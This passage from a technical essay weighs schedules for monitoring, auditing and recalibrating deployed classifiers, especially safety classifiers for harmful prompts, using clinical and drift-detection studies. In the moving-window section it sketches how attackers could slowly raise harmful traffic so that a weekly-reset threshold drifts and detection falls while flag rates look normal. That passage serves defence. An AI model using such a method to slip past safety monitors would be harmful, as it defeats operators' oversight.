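| Never | 291 | 291 | 0.603 |

Refitting the model every quarter was worse than leaving it alone, because 60 deaths are too few to estimate 15 parameters. The single-number correction worked best when it was frequent. Resetting a classifier's threshold is a similarly small correction, while retraining the classifier on a few new labels is more like refitting the model. The study probably overstates the benefit of frequent updates, because each update used one-year outcomes and was applied to patients from the next quarter, but a real hospital would have had to wait a year for those outcomes.

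In *Implementation of a dynamic model updating pipeline provides a systematic process*, Tanner, Diaz-Ordaz and Keogh (2024) compared two ways of updating a survival model for cystic fibrosis. In the first, they looked for a better model every year and adopted a new one in nine of ten years. In the second, they normally acted only if performance crossed a preset limit or a new predictor became available, and they changed the model in six years. Both approaches performed better overall than not updating. In the four years without a change under the second approach, its model was slightly better calibrated than the first approach's model. The approaches also used different statistical methods, so timing may not explain the difference.

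### Fixed schedules and alarms

Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared schedules with alarms more directly by running 3,933 machine-learning simulations in which a simple classifier could retrain only a limited number of times. In the main test, each stream had 10,000 items, the correct labels began to change halfway through, and the classifier could retrain up to 5, 10 or 20 times. One policy retrained at regular intervals and another when the recent error rate passed a limit. A third used ADWIN, which looks for a significant difference between older and newer errors. The table gives average accuracy after the change for models that stayed frozen between retrainings.

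| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Back-and-forth change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular intervals | 70% | 71% | 56% |
| Error limit | 62% | 61% | 60% |
| ADWIN | 61% | 55% | 58% |
| Never retrain | 49% | 50% | 53% |

The regular schedule performed best except when the labels kept switching back and forth, where the difference between it and the error-limit policy was not statistically significant. The error-limit policy used 66% to 77% of its retrainings before anything changed. ADWIN often missed the gradual change.

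The error limit may have performed poorly because it was set too close to the normal error rate, rather than because alarms work badly in general. The normal error rate was 23.8%, and the policy retrained when the rate over the last 200 items passed 27%. A rate measured on 200 items has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so chance alone would push about one independent window in seven over the limit. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) reports the opposite result from a synthetic test, in which retraining in response to errors balanced cost and accuracy much better than retraining at regular intervals.

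Both tests also assume that true labels are available, and Dasari assumes that each one arrives immediately. When the classifier learned from every label as it arrived, the choice of policy made no practical difference. Safety classifiers seldom get labels that fast, and their errors are harder to monitor because harmful prompts are rare. In a trial on card transactions, 3.5% of which were fraudulent, ADWIN used its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 settings. Many inputs in that data had shifted, but the shifts did not consistently make the classifier less accurate.

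Slow repairs can also make a schedule impossible to keep. When retraining was scheduled every 500 items but a new model took 520 items to enter service, every other retraining was skipped because the previous one was still in progress. Similarly, an operator with one team that takes ten days to label an audit can't run audits every six days.

Other methods weigh costs before retraining. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) presents an algorithm that compares the cost of retraining with the cost of using an out-of-date model. The algorithm retrained less often than methods that respond to every detected drift, and was more accurate. The method in *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) also accounts for uncertainty in the forecast of future performance.

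In all these studies, the decision is whether to retrain. A safety operator can respond to an alarm by checking the classifier first, which is cheaper than retraining. In the earlier example, a false alarm then costs $400 and leaves the classifier unchanged.

### Triggered updates of toxicity classifiers

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies triggered updating to classifiers that detect toxic comments. Its system compares a recent batch of comments with an older one and updates the classifier if any of seven measures passes its limit. One measure covers the text as a whole, and the others cover attacks on people's identity, the classifier's uncertainty, its toxicity scores and the share of comments that are toxic but missed. That last measure needs labels or a substitute for them.

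In the first test, the system compared earlier comments from the Civil Comments dataset with comments from 2017. The text as a whole had changed little, scoring 0.08 against a limit of 0.30. But identity attacks had risen by 3.3 percentage points and missed toxic comments by 1.2 points, so the system updated the classifier. In the second test, the classifier moved to a different dataset, DynaHate, whose comments people had written to fool classifiers. The whole-text score was still only 0.28. The limit is probably too high if a change of dataset doesn't reach it, so these tests don't show that whole-text measures are useless.

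Each update used 800 labeled examples, chosen mainly because the classifier was likely to get them wrong. The last column below is calculated from the accuracy and the share of missed comments that Xin and colleagues report.

| Test | Toxic comments flagged, before → after | Harmless comments flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 85% → 88% | 22% → 21% |
| DynaHate | 71% → 85% | 63% → 71% |

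On Civil Comments, the update improved detection without adding false alarms. On DynaHate, detection improved more, but false alarms also rose. A lower threshold would also increase both. The updated classifier had a new threshold, tuned on recent comments to catch 85% of toxic ones, while the old classifier kept its old threshold. Xin and colleagues did not test the old classifier with a new threshold, so retraining may have contributed little to the gain on DynaHate.

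They also tried updating on 800 random examples, half of them toxic, which raised detection to 85% on Civil Comments and 82% on DynaHate. But the error figures for these runs imply a test set with a smaller share of toxic comments, so the comparison with the chosen examples may not be fair. Each test compares one old batch with one new batch, so neither test shows how soon the alarm would sound on live traffic or how often it would sound falsely.

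### The harm of recalibrating too often

Frequent checks cost money, and frequent corrections can make a classifier worse. An operator who resets a 1% threshold every week on 1,000 fresh benign prompts gets a true false-positive rate that varies by about 0.3 percentage points from week to week, even if the traffic never changes. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reports the same problem in a simulation with a constant death rate, where every updating method left the model further from ideal calibration than no updating did. Calibration also got worse when Tanner and colleagues lowered their limits so that smaller changes led to an update.

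Using more data for each correction reduces the noise but slows the response. Pooling four weeks of prompts halves the variation in the threshold, but one week after a sudden change, three-quarters of the pooled prompts still predate it. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* uses a moving window of the latest 2,000 patients to update a model for hospital patients with COVID-19.

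A moving window also lets a patient attacker shift the baseline. Suppose the operator resets the threshold every week so that it flags 1% of recent traffic. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, this catches 75% of harmful prompts at first. If attackers then raise the harmful share of traffic by 0.1 percentage points a week, the threshold never rises by more than 0.05 in a week, which is less than half its sampling error with 1,000 prompts. After 20 weeks, the classifier catches only 45% of harmful prompts, but the flag rate has stayed at 1%, so a chart of flags would look normal. Setting the threshold on the original reference set prevents this.

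Recalibrating a classifier before anyone knows why it became miscalibrated can also be a mistake. In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that finds a cancer model miscalibrated because the hospital's laboratory grades tumors unusually. If the laboratory is about to adopt the standard method, the hospital should keep the original model, because a recalibrated one would be miscalibrated soon after the switch. A safety classifier could have the same problem if a film or news story prompts many harmless questions about poison for two weeks. If the operator raises the threshold to reduce false alarms, the classifier will miss more real attacks, and the operator will have to lower the threshold again when interest fades.

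Retraining carries a further risk, because a model can influence the data it later learns from. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) reports on a simulation by Akhil Vaid and colleagues with data from 130,000 critical-care admissions. A model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after retraining. One plausible cause is that doctors act on a warning and save the patient, so the records link dangerous signs with survival. A safety classifier can also distort its own training data. If reviewers label only the prompts it flags, the attacks it misses never enter the new training set as harmful.

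Finally, other people rely on the scores. Tanner and colleagues warn that abrupt changes in predictions are likely to confuse doctors and patients. If a classifier's threshold moves every week, its customers and reviewers can't tell whether a rise in flags comes from more attacks or from the latest adjustment.

### A schedule with three clocks

We have not found a study that tests a complete schedule of checks on a deployed safety classifier. The schedule below combines the cost formula with the evidence from other fields, and its numbers come from the invented example.

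| Clock | What the operator does | When | Response to a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score monitoring | Compare recent scores, flag rates, languages and prompt lengths with a fixed reference period, and count missing scores | Continuously | Re-score the stored prompts and bring the next audit forward, but leave the threshold alone |
| Labeled audit | Label a sample of recent traffic and run newly collected attacks | Weekly at first | Find the cause, then choose a repair |
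| Interval review | Compare the record of past audits with the failure rate assumed at the start | After each audit | Shorten the interval |

During monitoring, the choice of detector affects how many audits are wasted on false alarms. On streams with no change, Leong measured false-alarm rates of 2.0% to 9.5% for the KS detector described earlier. A sequential test on the same classifiers raised false alarms on at most 1% of streams.

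The audit can estimate the false-positive rate from a few hundred labels. In the first example of live traffic, the classifier flagged 1,069 of 100,000 prompts. If reviewers label a random sample of 200 flagged prompts and find 187 harmless, probably about 93.5% of all flags are false alarms, or roughly 1,000 prompts. Since almost all of the traffic is benign, the false-positive rate is about 1.0%.

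Missed attacks are much harder to find. In the same example, only 30 of the 98,931 unflagged prompts were harmful, so reading 1,000 of them at random would find at least one only about a quarter of the time. Reviewers will find more by reading prompts that scored just below the threshold or that a second classifier flagged. Neither sample gives an unbiased true-positive rate, and they can miss an attack that fools both classifiers. The operator therefore also needs to test the classifier on recent attacks collected elsewhere.

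To avoid reacting to noise, the operator can decide in advance what justifies a repair. One reasonable rule is to repair the classifier if the false-positive rate is at least double or at most half its original target, if detection of any category falls by a preset amount, or if two audits in a row show a smaller error in the same direction. The target and the original reference set stay fixed. Non-urgent repairs can wait for a monthly release, with notice to customers.

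A few clean audits are weak evidence for a longer interval. If the classifier loses its calibration once every 90 days on average, it still has a 79% chance of going three weeks without a failure. The operator needs about 270 days without a failure to be 95% confident that failures are no more frequent than the assumed rate. Doubling the interval to two weeks is reasonable at that point. If the original estimate was right, the two-week interval brings the total cost to $184 a day, compared with the minimum of $133.

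A failure should shorten the interval much faster. After one confirmed failure that did not come from an update, the operator can move to two audits a week for the next two months. Even if this is overcautious, the total cost is only $153 a day. Because users adapt to a new model gradually, audits should stay at least weekly for the first month or two after a major release, however good the earlier record is.
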